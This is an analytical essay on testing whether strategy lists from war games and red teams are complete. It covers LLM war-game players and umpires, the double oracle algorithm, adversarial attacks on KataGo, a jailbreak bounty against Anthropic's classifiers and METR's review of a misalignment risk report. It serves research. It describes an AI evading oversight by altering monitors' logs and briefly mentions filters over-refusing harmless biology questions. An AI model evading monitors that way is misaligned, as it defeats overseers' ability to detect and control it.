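The need for secure communications came up in only one of RAND's four runs about uncontrolled AI agents. Another hundred runs might have revealed much more, but each would have needed a new group of qualified people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now act as the players and the umpire at little cost. Using them helps test whether a strategy list is complete only if the extra runs produce moves that earlier runs did not.

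### What changes when models play

Designers normally run a human game once or twice with a single group, according to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, but they can now run a scenario with AI players thousands of times. The computer also logs every move and whatever reasoning the organisers ask for.

With language models as players, organisers can also change one condition and hold the rest fixed. This is hard with people, because they remember the last game. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war, and they avoided it again when the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran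 each version only a few times, so the cause is uncertain. But a list compiled from the first two versions would have left out nuclear use, and more runs of those versions might not have added it.

### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and a copy of themselves once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose the actions from a menu of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

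*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side made nuclear threats in every game and that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident.

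No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. A list compiled from the roughly 650 actions in the tournament would therefore lack more than a quarter of the 30 options offered to the models. The tournament could not test whether those 30 were complete, because the models could not choose anything else.

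Panda and Reddie object that such games provide data on language models, not on human behaviour. This objection, like Levine's complaint about "ersatz people", matters little when the games are used to find options, but it is serious for anyone who takes the missing concessions as a sign that real leaders would not make any.

Conditions made a large difference here too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the top versions of the models might have played differently.

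### An AI plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0 as Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The players found this response realistic, and it divided them over whether to keep pressing.

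The players and four outside experts on Russia also found the model too rational in some circumstances. It never made a nuclear threat, used a private channel between leaders or acted disproportionately. Wolfe partly blames the organisers' prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. Payne's models, by contrast, made nuclear threats in every game. A model's omission of a move in one set-up is therefore poor evidence that it would omit the move in another.

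The model also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The game master, who checked its moves for obvious errors, allowed the move, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Deleting the move for that reason would be a mistake, because Russia could still declare a zone on false legal grounds, and the claim was plausible enough to make the NATO players argue about how to answer it.

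### Do a thousand runs search more widely?

If a move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each run, a thousand independent runs have about a 63 per cent chance of including it. No number of runs will include a move that the model never makes. The benefit of extra runs therefore depends on how much models repeat themselves and each other.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar each pair was, with 1 as the maximum. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models added less variety than one might hope.

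These figures overstate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of such answers score above 0.8. But pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

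Counting ideas is more informative for someone checking a list. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The answers included 37 different comparisons, but the 617 that gave a single metaphor contained only 11 of them. The other 26 appeared only in the 132 answers that offered several metaphors. If the same holds for moves in a war game, an organiser would do better to ask each AI player for ten possible moves per turn than to run the game ten times as often.

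Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so people might favour the river as well. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and AI ideas, with 990 from each source. Among the ideas from GPT-4o, an older model, 47.8 per cent were distinct, compared with 98.8 per cent of those from people. The most diverse AI ideas came from giving the models varied personas and having them reason step by step. Those ideas were at least as diverse as people's on this measure but less diverse on a second one.

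The personas may account for most of the variety. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports that reasoning before each move reduced the variety of a small model's play in 21 of 24 comparisons. The games were versions of noughts and crosses, though, which offer much less to discover than a crisis does.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and seven models play a game about a race to develop AI, in which companies choose between safe and faster, unsafe development in each round. It sorts the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. The people showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 showed two and GPT-5-nano kept to three in 95 per cent of its plays. Some of this gap is probably due to sample size, as there were 340 human players but only 60 plays by each model.

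### Searching for moves that win

Language models also tend to offer strategies that look sensible but do not win. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat them in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several contests. The models' allocations were plausible but poorly adjusted to what opponents did.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, took a more direct approach in its Gamebreaker programme, which tried to use AI to find strategies that unbalance a game. If one side starts winning nearly every time, the designers have overlooked either a strong move or a fault in the rules, and someone has to find out which. A program that searches for winning moves may not repeat itself the way language models do. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to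 another.

### When the umpire is a model

An AI umpire can decide which of these moves work, but it may rule differently on the same move a second time. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this on 378 moves from nine games about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The players followed a script, so nobody reacted to the rulings. For each move, the player estimated the chance of success, the umpire set a target, and the roll of a 20-sided die determined whether the move passed. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

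| Who sets the target | Moves that pass, out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change when the same umpire rules again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rulebook formula, from the player's odds and arguments | 271 | – | None |
| An AI that may adjust the rulebook's target | 258 to 279 | 18 to 20 | 3 to 6% |
| An AI that sets the target freely | 251 to 287 | 38 to 47 | 14 to 16% |
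| A panel of four AIs, using the middle view | 279 | 40 | Not measured |

The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so it passed only eight more moves in total.

Epstein could not tell which rulings were wrong, because the scenario has no correct answers and no human experts judged the same moves. The AI umpires were clearly inconsistent, and there was little sign of it in their answers. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. They also disagreed with each other about as much when the outcome matched the rulebook's as when it did not.

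Of the traditional practices, tying the umpire to a rulebook helped most, while recording the panel's disagreement and allowing "not sure" did not help. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that ran the original exercise and could profit if more people adopt these methods. The unfavourable results make the study somewhat more credible, but someone else should repeat it.

The exercise's most useful result for a strategy list is that a finding based on many rulings held up better than one based on few. The first depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every umpire's first set of rulings. The second depended on 15 and changed under four of the six AI umpires. A new option may come up only once, so its place on the list can depend on a single ruling. With a free umpire, a second ruling would have roughly a one in seven chance of going the other way.

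Umpires can also err consistently in one direction. Suppose a model playing the suspect AI system proposes to hide its activity by altering the monitors' logs. An umpire that accepts only familiar moves might rule this out, and the analysts would go on monitoring when they should halt. If the government's side proposes to talk the system into reporting its own hidden copies, a lenient umpire might let this succeed, and the analysts would add an option that looks better than halting but would not work.

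An organiser looking for missing options should prefer a lenient umpire, as long as people check the results. A good option that the umpire rejects may be lost, as the dive bombers might have been at the Midway rehearsal, whereas people can still test a bad option that gets through. In Epstein's games, the players expected 58.5 per cent of their moves to succeed on average, while the umpires, including the rulebook, gave the moves average chances of 67 to 77 per cent. Only a human review could show whether those chances were too high.

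Using the same model as player and umpire adds a further risk, because the umpire may dismiss as implausible the same moves that the players were unlikely to propose. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of such games and argues that nobody should use them for planning without a safety case that others can audit. That rule is sensible for anyone who relies on a game's outcome, but it seems too strict when the game is used to search for options.

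### Making model runs useful

Using several models costs little and is worth doing, although their similarity limits the gain. Varied roles look more promising than they once did. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a US–China crisis and found that telling a model its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models seem to respond more to assigned personas. When GPT-5-nano was ahead in Pham and colleagues' races with three to five companies, it chose unsafe development 6 per cent of the time with the most cautious personas and 63 per cent with the boldest. Organisers should vary objectives and deadlines as well as roles, and let players propose their own moves.

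People should then review the unusual moves, starting with those that came up only once across all the runs. RAND's search for recurring themes would miss many of these. For each unusual move, the reviewer should ask whether a close variant would work, as with the safety zone.

The organisers also need people to play the same scenario with the same briefing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a bargaining game about Greenland, calls this the strongest next check on its results. It proposes giving people the same eight actions as the models. If players could instead choose any move, the organisers could count the moves that people made and no model did. If people made 60 different moves and a thousand model runs included only 45 of them, the models missed a quarter of what the people found. The people should probably play in person, because when Schaeffer and colleagues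 tried to collect metaphors from people online, they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

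## When a red team's failure to find an attack proves a list sufficient

More runs and more varied players improve the search for missing options, but they cannot show that nothing important is still missing. In one kind of game, though, if each side searches every strategy open to it and neither finds an improvement, both lists are sufficient, however short.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum reached this result in their 2003 paper *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. They were planning routes for a robot that has to cross a mapped building while an adversary's hidden sensors watch for it. In this zero-sum game, the robot's strategies are the possible paths and the adversary's are the possible sensor placements.

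A table of every path against every placement can be too big to write out. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by starting with one strategy for each side and adding others only when they help. An "oracle" is a procedure that takes the other side's current play and returns a best response from the full set of strategies, not only those listed. In each round, a computer solves the game on the two short lists, which usually gives each side a random mixture of its listed strategies. Each side's oracle then finds a best response to the other side's mixture and adds it to that side's list. The algorithm stops when neither oracle can improve on its side's current play.

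Rock, paper, scissors shows the whole process in three rounds. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and both players start with only rock on their lists.

| Round | Each player's list | Best play on those lists | Best response from the full set | What the response earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | No move does better than the others | 0 |

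In the second round both players stop playing rock, because paper does better than rock against either move on the list. That leaves them open to scissors, which the oracles find. In the third round every move earns 0 on average against an even mixture of the three, so the algorithm stops.

These final lists are complete only because the game has three moves. Suppose it had a fourth, string, which loses to the other three and draws with itself. The oracles would evaluate string in every round but never select it, because another move always does better. The algorithm would stop with the same three moves, so the lists would be sufficient but incomplete.

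The same thing happened in the robot problem on a larger scale. In one version the adversary had 328 possible sensor placements, and the algorithm stopped after 47 rounds. The algorithm starts with one placement and adds at most one per round, so at least 280 of the 328 were never on the list. McMahan and colleagues point out that the robot's list doesn't need paths that go far out of the way.

### Why stopping is a proof

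When the algorithm stops, one player, Blue, has a mixture that earns an average of *v* against the mixture of the other player, Red. Red's oracle has searched all of Red's possible strategies and found none that holds Blue's mixture below *v*, so Blue can guarantee an average of at least *v*. Blue's oracle has likewise searched all of Blue's possible strategies and found none that earns more than *v* against Red's mixture, so Red can hold Blue to *v*. The value of the full game is therefore *v*. The oracles' searches included every strategy missing from the lists, so adding one would give neither player a reason to change.

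The two searches put bounds on the value of the game even before the algorithm stops. In the first round of rock, paper, scissors, Blue's best response to rock earns 1, and Red's best response would hold Blue's rock to −1, so the value lies between −1 and 1. McMahan and colleagues track the gap between these bounds and can stop the algorithm early once the gap is small enough to ignore.

The proof has two conditions. The first is that somebody has defined the full set of strategies. They don't have to list every strategy. In the robot example, a standard shortest-path method finds the best path through the building without checking each one. The set can even be infinite, and *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) gives a method for finding an approximate solution in such games. But the definition has to match what the players can really do. If the programmer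 of rock, paper, scissors forgot about scissors, the algorithm would stop in the second round and recommend always playing paper, and a real opponent could win every time by playing scissors. The programmer would have made the same mistake as an analyst with an incomplete list, but earlier, when defining the game.

The other condition is that the search is exact. Suppose the program does include scissors, but its oracle tries only a few moves and misses scissors. The algorithm again stops at paper, and its output doesn't show whether no better move exists or the oracle failed to find one.

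An approximate search can still prove something if the size of its error is known. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if every search comes within ε of the best response, neither side can gain more than ε by changing its play once the algorithm stops. With an ε of 0.01, that would be almost as good as an exact search. But a search that misses scissors when the opponent plays paper has an error of 1, and a guarantee that nobody can gain more than 1 is useless in a game where a win is worth 1. A human red team usually doesn't even know its ε, because it would need to know the best possible attack to work out how far its own best attack falls short.

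Even with an exact search, the algorithm may take too long to stop. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in some enormous games. But they construct games that need vastly more. In one, both players pick a whole number below some limit. The bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The best response to any number is the next one up, so the lists grow by one number at a time. With a limit of a million and a start at zero, this takes about a million rounds. A team that stopped after a hundred rounds would have an answer to every attack found so far but would still lose to the next number.

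The proof also depends on the game being zero-sum. Suppose two countries can each race to build a weapon or hold back. Each does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If each list starts with only racing, the best response to racing is to race, and the algorithm stops immediately. Restraint is on neither list, although both countries would prefer mutual restraint and neither would then want to break it. The oracles don't find it because each one searches only for what its own side could gain by moving alone. This is a serious limitation for a list of responses to an AI race, since some of the most valuable options may be agreements.

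### KataGo

The board game Go meets one of the two conditions. It is zero-sum and its rules define every legal move, but it has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute an exact best response. Go therefore shows what happens when the set of strategies is clear and only the search is imperfect.

KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. This training was in effect a long search for moves that beat the current version of the program, and it used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Enthusiasts and professionals had also been playing and analysing games with it since 2019. Together, the training and the games tested KataGo far more than most red-team exercises test their targets.

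Wang, Gleave and colleagues found two serious weaknesses in the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained new programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first program won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead, by getting it to end the game too early. After they patched KataGo to prevent this, the same program lost all 1,000 games.

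The patch would have looked perfect if it had been tested only against the attack it was meant to stop. But a second attacker, trained against the patched version, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, often while KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is still above 99 per cent. This attacker won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Unpatched KataGo, searching ten million positions per move, still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

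Amateurs easily beat the attackers at Go. But a Go expert among the researchers learned the ring attack from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Years of self-play and public use had apparently not revealed a strategy simple enough for a person to carry out.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. By the following May, the attacker could not win any of 50 games against a retrained version. After more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching more deeply.

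### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the extra training that KataGo's developers had introduced. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program that they built with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

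| Defence | Games won by earlier attacks | Games won by an attacker trained against the defence | Positions the defender searched per move against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | None | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

All three defences did well against the attacks that existed when the researchers built them, but failed against a new attacker. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. One attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 per cent of games this way when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

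The nine rounds are the closest to the double oracle algorithm, with training in place of an exact oracle. In rounds five, six and eight the attackers did rather badly, so KataGo seemed to have become hard to beat. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, also beat the KataGo versions from those three rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions had been no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. If the project had ended after round five, the researchers would probably have attributed that attacker's poor results to KataGo's defence.

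This mistake is tempting because it saves money. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so the search is the obvious place to cut costs.

The nine rounds also show that whether a list is complete depends on its level of detail. All of the attackers used the ring, but their rings differed in size, location and the stones inside. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against one variant about as easily as another. A list with the single entry "ring" would have been complete for them, but not for KataGo, whose defence against one variant often failed against the next. A defender who ticks off "ring" after training against a few examples is treating attacks with very different payoffs as one, like the analyst who put genuine compliance and concealment in the same category.

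The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096. They define robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train a successful attacker. This standard is less demanding than having no weakness, but an approximate search can provide evidence about it.

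### Red teams and AI safeguards

Red teams that test a chatbot's safeguards can't rely on either condition. Defining the attacker's strategies as every possible text up to the maximum length would leave out anything the attacker does outside the conversation, and nobody can search even those texts completely. Most military and political exercises can't rely on either condition too, so AI safeguards are unusual mainly in how carefully companies have measured the search effort.

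*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of the largest such tests. The classifiers are filters that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. Participants had ten test questions, and a language model graded how much harmful detail they obtained. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours of attempts (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs, which it checked against a survey of the participants.

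Anthropic then held a public trial, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The filters had changed between the two tests, so the first group may not have overlooked the same weakness. Even so, anyone who had taken the first result as proof that no universal jailbreak was possible would have had to withdraw the claim.

The first test took the equivalent of more than two years of full-time work by one person, but that is small compared with what a popular chatbot faces once it is in use. If a million users each spent one minute looking for a way past the filters, they would spend over 16,000 hours in total. Most of them would be much less skilled than the test's participants, but they would also be a far more varied group.

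Anthropic has since redesigned the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with classifiers that assess a question and its answer together, a two-stage screening process, and probes that monitor the model's internal activity. HackerOne's participants attacked this version too. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States tested various versions of the system, as did FAR.AI, a research institute where several of the people behind the Go studies work. Using several organisations reduces the risk of shared blind spots, but a redesign makes earlier searches less informative. In terms of the double oracle algorithm, the defender has changed its strategy, so the attacker has to start a new search.

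A company can also rely less on the red team's search by blocking more than it needs to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strict biology filters. Amodei says that missing very few dangerous requests means refusing a significant number of harmless ones, and that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. A broad filter can stop some attacks that nobody has thought of, but it also refuses some legitimate questions. The people who ask them would benefit from a narrower filter if anyone could show that it was enough.

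Some failures don't involve a clever attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest assessment of its models, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Red teams usually test the safeguards that a company believes it is running. If the company is wrong, even a perfect search for ways past those safeguards might not reveal the problem.

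AI control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if a model were working against its developers. Their results are only as reliable as the red team's search for strategies.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has to judge more than whether one filter works. Its risk reports assess whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and whether this could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk is low, based on eight claims, one of which is that "threat modeling is sufficient". This is very close to saying that a strategy list is sufficient, and the discussion of it takes up about two of the report's 186 pages.

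Anthropic also claims that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It gives four separate arguments, and says each one alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can reasonably support a stronger conclusion, as long as a model that misled one kind of test would not easily mislead the others.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher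 risk if one existed. They had also seen examples omitted from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not search for failures themselves. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It is therefore better evidence of how strong Anthropic's argument is than of how the models would behave. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusions changed.

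A red team searches the strategies that a model might use. METR instead argues that the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, which makes that set of strategies smaller. It doesn't matter if the list omits a plan that the model can't carry out. This partly makes up for the lack of an exact search, but only until the models improve. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports.

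## Estimating from repeated runs how many options remain unseen

Outside a few games with clear rules, nobody can search every strategy. But an organiser who runs an exercise several times can estimate how many options the players have missed, using methods from ecology and codebreaking. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wondered how many new species another two years would bring. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good had to allow for elements of German ciphers that had not appeared in any message they had seen. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews the statistics that ecologists now use for such problems.

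The methods depend on the options that rarely come up. An option that came up only once could easily have been missed, so if there are many like it, others probably were missed. Options that come up in every run provide almost no information about what is missing.

### Ten runs and forty options

Suppose organisers run a war game ten times with different players and list the options mentioned in each run, counting each option once per run. The ten lists have 120 entries in total and contain 40 distinct options. Of these, 12 came up in only one run and 6 came up in exactly two.

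Twelve options appeared in only one of the ten runs, so the average run contains 1.2 options that no other run produced. The order of the runs doesn't matter, so an eleventh run should add about as many new ones. These 12 options account for 12 of the 120 entries, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about one in ten entries in the next run will be new.

The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for the total number of options. If *D* is the number of distinct options seen in *T* runs, *Q*₁ the number seen in one run only and *Q*₂ the number seen in exactly two, the bound is:

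*D* + ((*T* − 1)/*T*) × *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂) = 40 + (9/10) × 12²/(2 × 6) = 50.8

To estimate how many options remain unseen from the 1.2 new ones expected in the next run, the organisers need to know how likely each unseen option is to appear. They can first use the number of options seen twice to estimate how likely an option seen once is to appear in a given run. Good and Turing's method estimates this chance as 2*Q*₂/((*T* − 1)*Q*₁), which is 12/108, or one in nine. An option that nobody has found is presumably no easier to find than one that came up once, so its chance is at most one in nine. At least 1.2 × 9 = 10.8 unseen options would therefore be needed to produce 1.2 new ones per run.

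There are therefore about 51 options in total, and the players have missed about 11 of them. If some of the unseen options are much harder to find than those seen only once, the true total is higher. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 43 to 81 options, so after ten runs the players may have missed as few as three or as many as 41.

On these figures, each further run would find about a tenth of the options still unseen, so later runs would add fewer new ones. About 14 more runs would bring the list to 95 per cent of the estimated 51 options. After about 50 more runs, every option would probably have come up at least twice, and the estimated number of unseen options would then fall to zero.

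### Two teams and their overlap

With only two lists, an organiser can use a simpler method called capture-recapture. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch carry marks. Suppose one team lists 30 options and another lists 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the options, its 24 are 60 per cent of the total, so the total is 24/0.6 = 40. Between them, the teams have listed 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so four remain unseen.

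The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Suppose there are actually 60 options, but both teams come from the same ministry and neither would ever think of 20 of them. If the first team finds 30 of the other 40 and the second finds 24, they would share about 18 by chance. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 40. Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one looks mainly for military responses and the other for diplomatic ones, they might share only six, and the estimate would rise to 120.

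Software engineers use the method when several people inspect the same document for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its introduction in this field to 1992. In an early test, inspectors said the estimates seemed plausible. This is weak support, because Gettys's subjects were very bad at judging how much they had missed.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues ran a better test, using documents whose defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA separately read system specifications, such as those for a cash machine (29 defects) and a car park (27 defects). The researchers then applied several formulas to the results from every possible combination of inspectors and compared the estimated defect counts with the true ones.

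The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best formulas were those that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their typical errors were 5 to 16 per cent. Formulas of Chao's type came closest on average but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. RAND ran its AI crisis four times, which would just meet the minimum, but the possible responses to such a crisis are far less well defined than the defects in a 17-page document.

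### When new options stop appearing

An organiser may instead have a series of runs that produced nothing new. If each run has a chance *p* of producing an option not on the list, the chance that *n* runs in a row produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5 per cent. So after *n* such runs, the organiser can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of something new in the next run is below about 3/*n*.

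If none of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had produced a response missing from a list fixed beforehand, the chance of the next game producing one would be below 7 per cent. For the 26 games in RAND's economic report, the limit would be 12 per cent. Both figures are hypothetical, because nobody has reported that either series stopped producing new responses. Where organisers add to the list as they go, only the runs since the last addition count. If the last new response came in game 33 of 43, only the last ten games count and the limit is about 30 per cent.

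Many options can remain unseen even when the next run has a low chance of revealing a new one. A 7 per cent chance could come from one unseen option that appears in 7 per cent of runs, or from about 70 that each appear in one run in a thousand.

### A war game with 115 teams

Few war games have been run often enough for these calculations. The International Crisis Wargame is an exception. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports its results for 115 teams with 580 players in total. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with a neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario the neighbour stirs up an uprising there, and in the second it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. There was no opponent or umpire, and the second scenario did not depend on what a team had done in the first, so all 115 teams faced the same first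 scenario and the 97 that played on faced the same second one.

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance that another team would launch one is below 3/115, or 2.6 per cent. But this limit applies only to the same scenario. In the second scenario, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four versions of each scenario, which differed in whether each side could disable the other's nuclear command by cyberattack. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of the teams that could do this but were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, while no team without the ability did. Each version had only about 29 teams, so the limit for the next team in any one version of the first scenario rises from 2.6 to about 10 per cent.

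The teams ticked actions on a preset list of 16, which can't reveal options missing from the list, but they also wrote out their plans. Some planned to hand the authority to launch nuclear weapons to lower commanders or automatic systems, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. Schneider and colleagues had already learned of both options from earlier scholarship, not from the game. Still, researchers could sort the 115 written plans for the first scenario into distinct options and apply Chao's formula. The estimate would omit any options that players think of only after an opponent has moved, because the game's designers left out the opponent to make the runs comparable.

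### Lessons from software testing

Software testers have far more runs to work with. A fuzzer is a program that looks for faults in another program by feeding it millions of varied inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal and each path through the program's code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer tested image-decoding software for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After a week |
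|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 | 5,392 |
| Paths that only one input took | 447 | 95 | Not given |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24. A tester who looked only at the time since the last new path would have wrongly concluded that new paths had become more likely, because that time was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second. The 3/*n* rule has a similar weakness when organisers add to the list as they go, because it then ignores everything before the last new option. The Good–Turing estimate uses all the runs, counting the options that appeared only once across them.

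The estimates of the total were less accurate. The first was almost 1,000 paths higher than the final one, and the second was lower than the number of paths the fuzzer later found. After 24 hours Böhme's display showed about 98 per cent of paths covered, when the true figure was at most 95 per cent. An organiser with ten runs should expect larger errors than a tester with millions.

One probable reason is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from those that reached new paths, so its chance of finding a particular fault rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias. War gamers who read the reports of earlier runs adapt in much the same way. This probably helps them find options, but it makes the estimate less reliable.

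The Good–Turing estimate can also be too cautious. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme found that testers who used Good–Turing to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much time as with their own estimator, which had a fifth of the typical error. New finds often arrive together, so an average of 1.2 new options per run doesn't mean that almost every run will produce one. In the worked example, all 12 once-only options might have come from a single run in which the players took the crisis in an unexpected direction. If so, most further runs would add nothing and a few might add a great deal, so organisers should check for this.

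Böhme also warns that the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, an estimate from runs with one language model would cover only the options that model could propose.

### Checking the assumptions

All the formulas assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the ten runs came from five groups that each played twice and did the same thing both times. No option would appear in only one run, so the estimated number of unseen options would be zero however many the groups had missed. Real series are less extreme, but 43 games with the same few facilitators probably provide less information than 43 independent ones.

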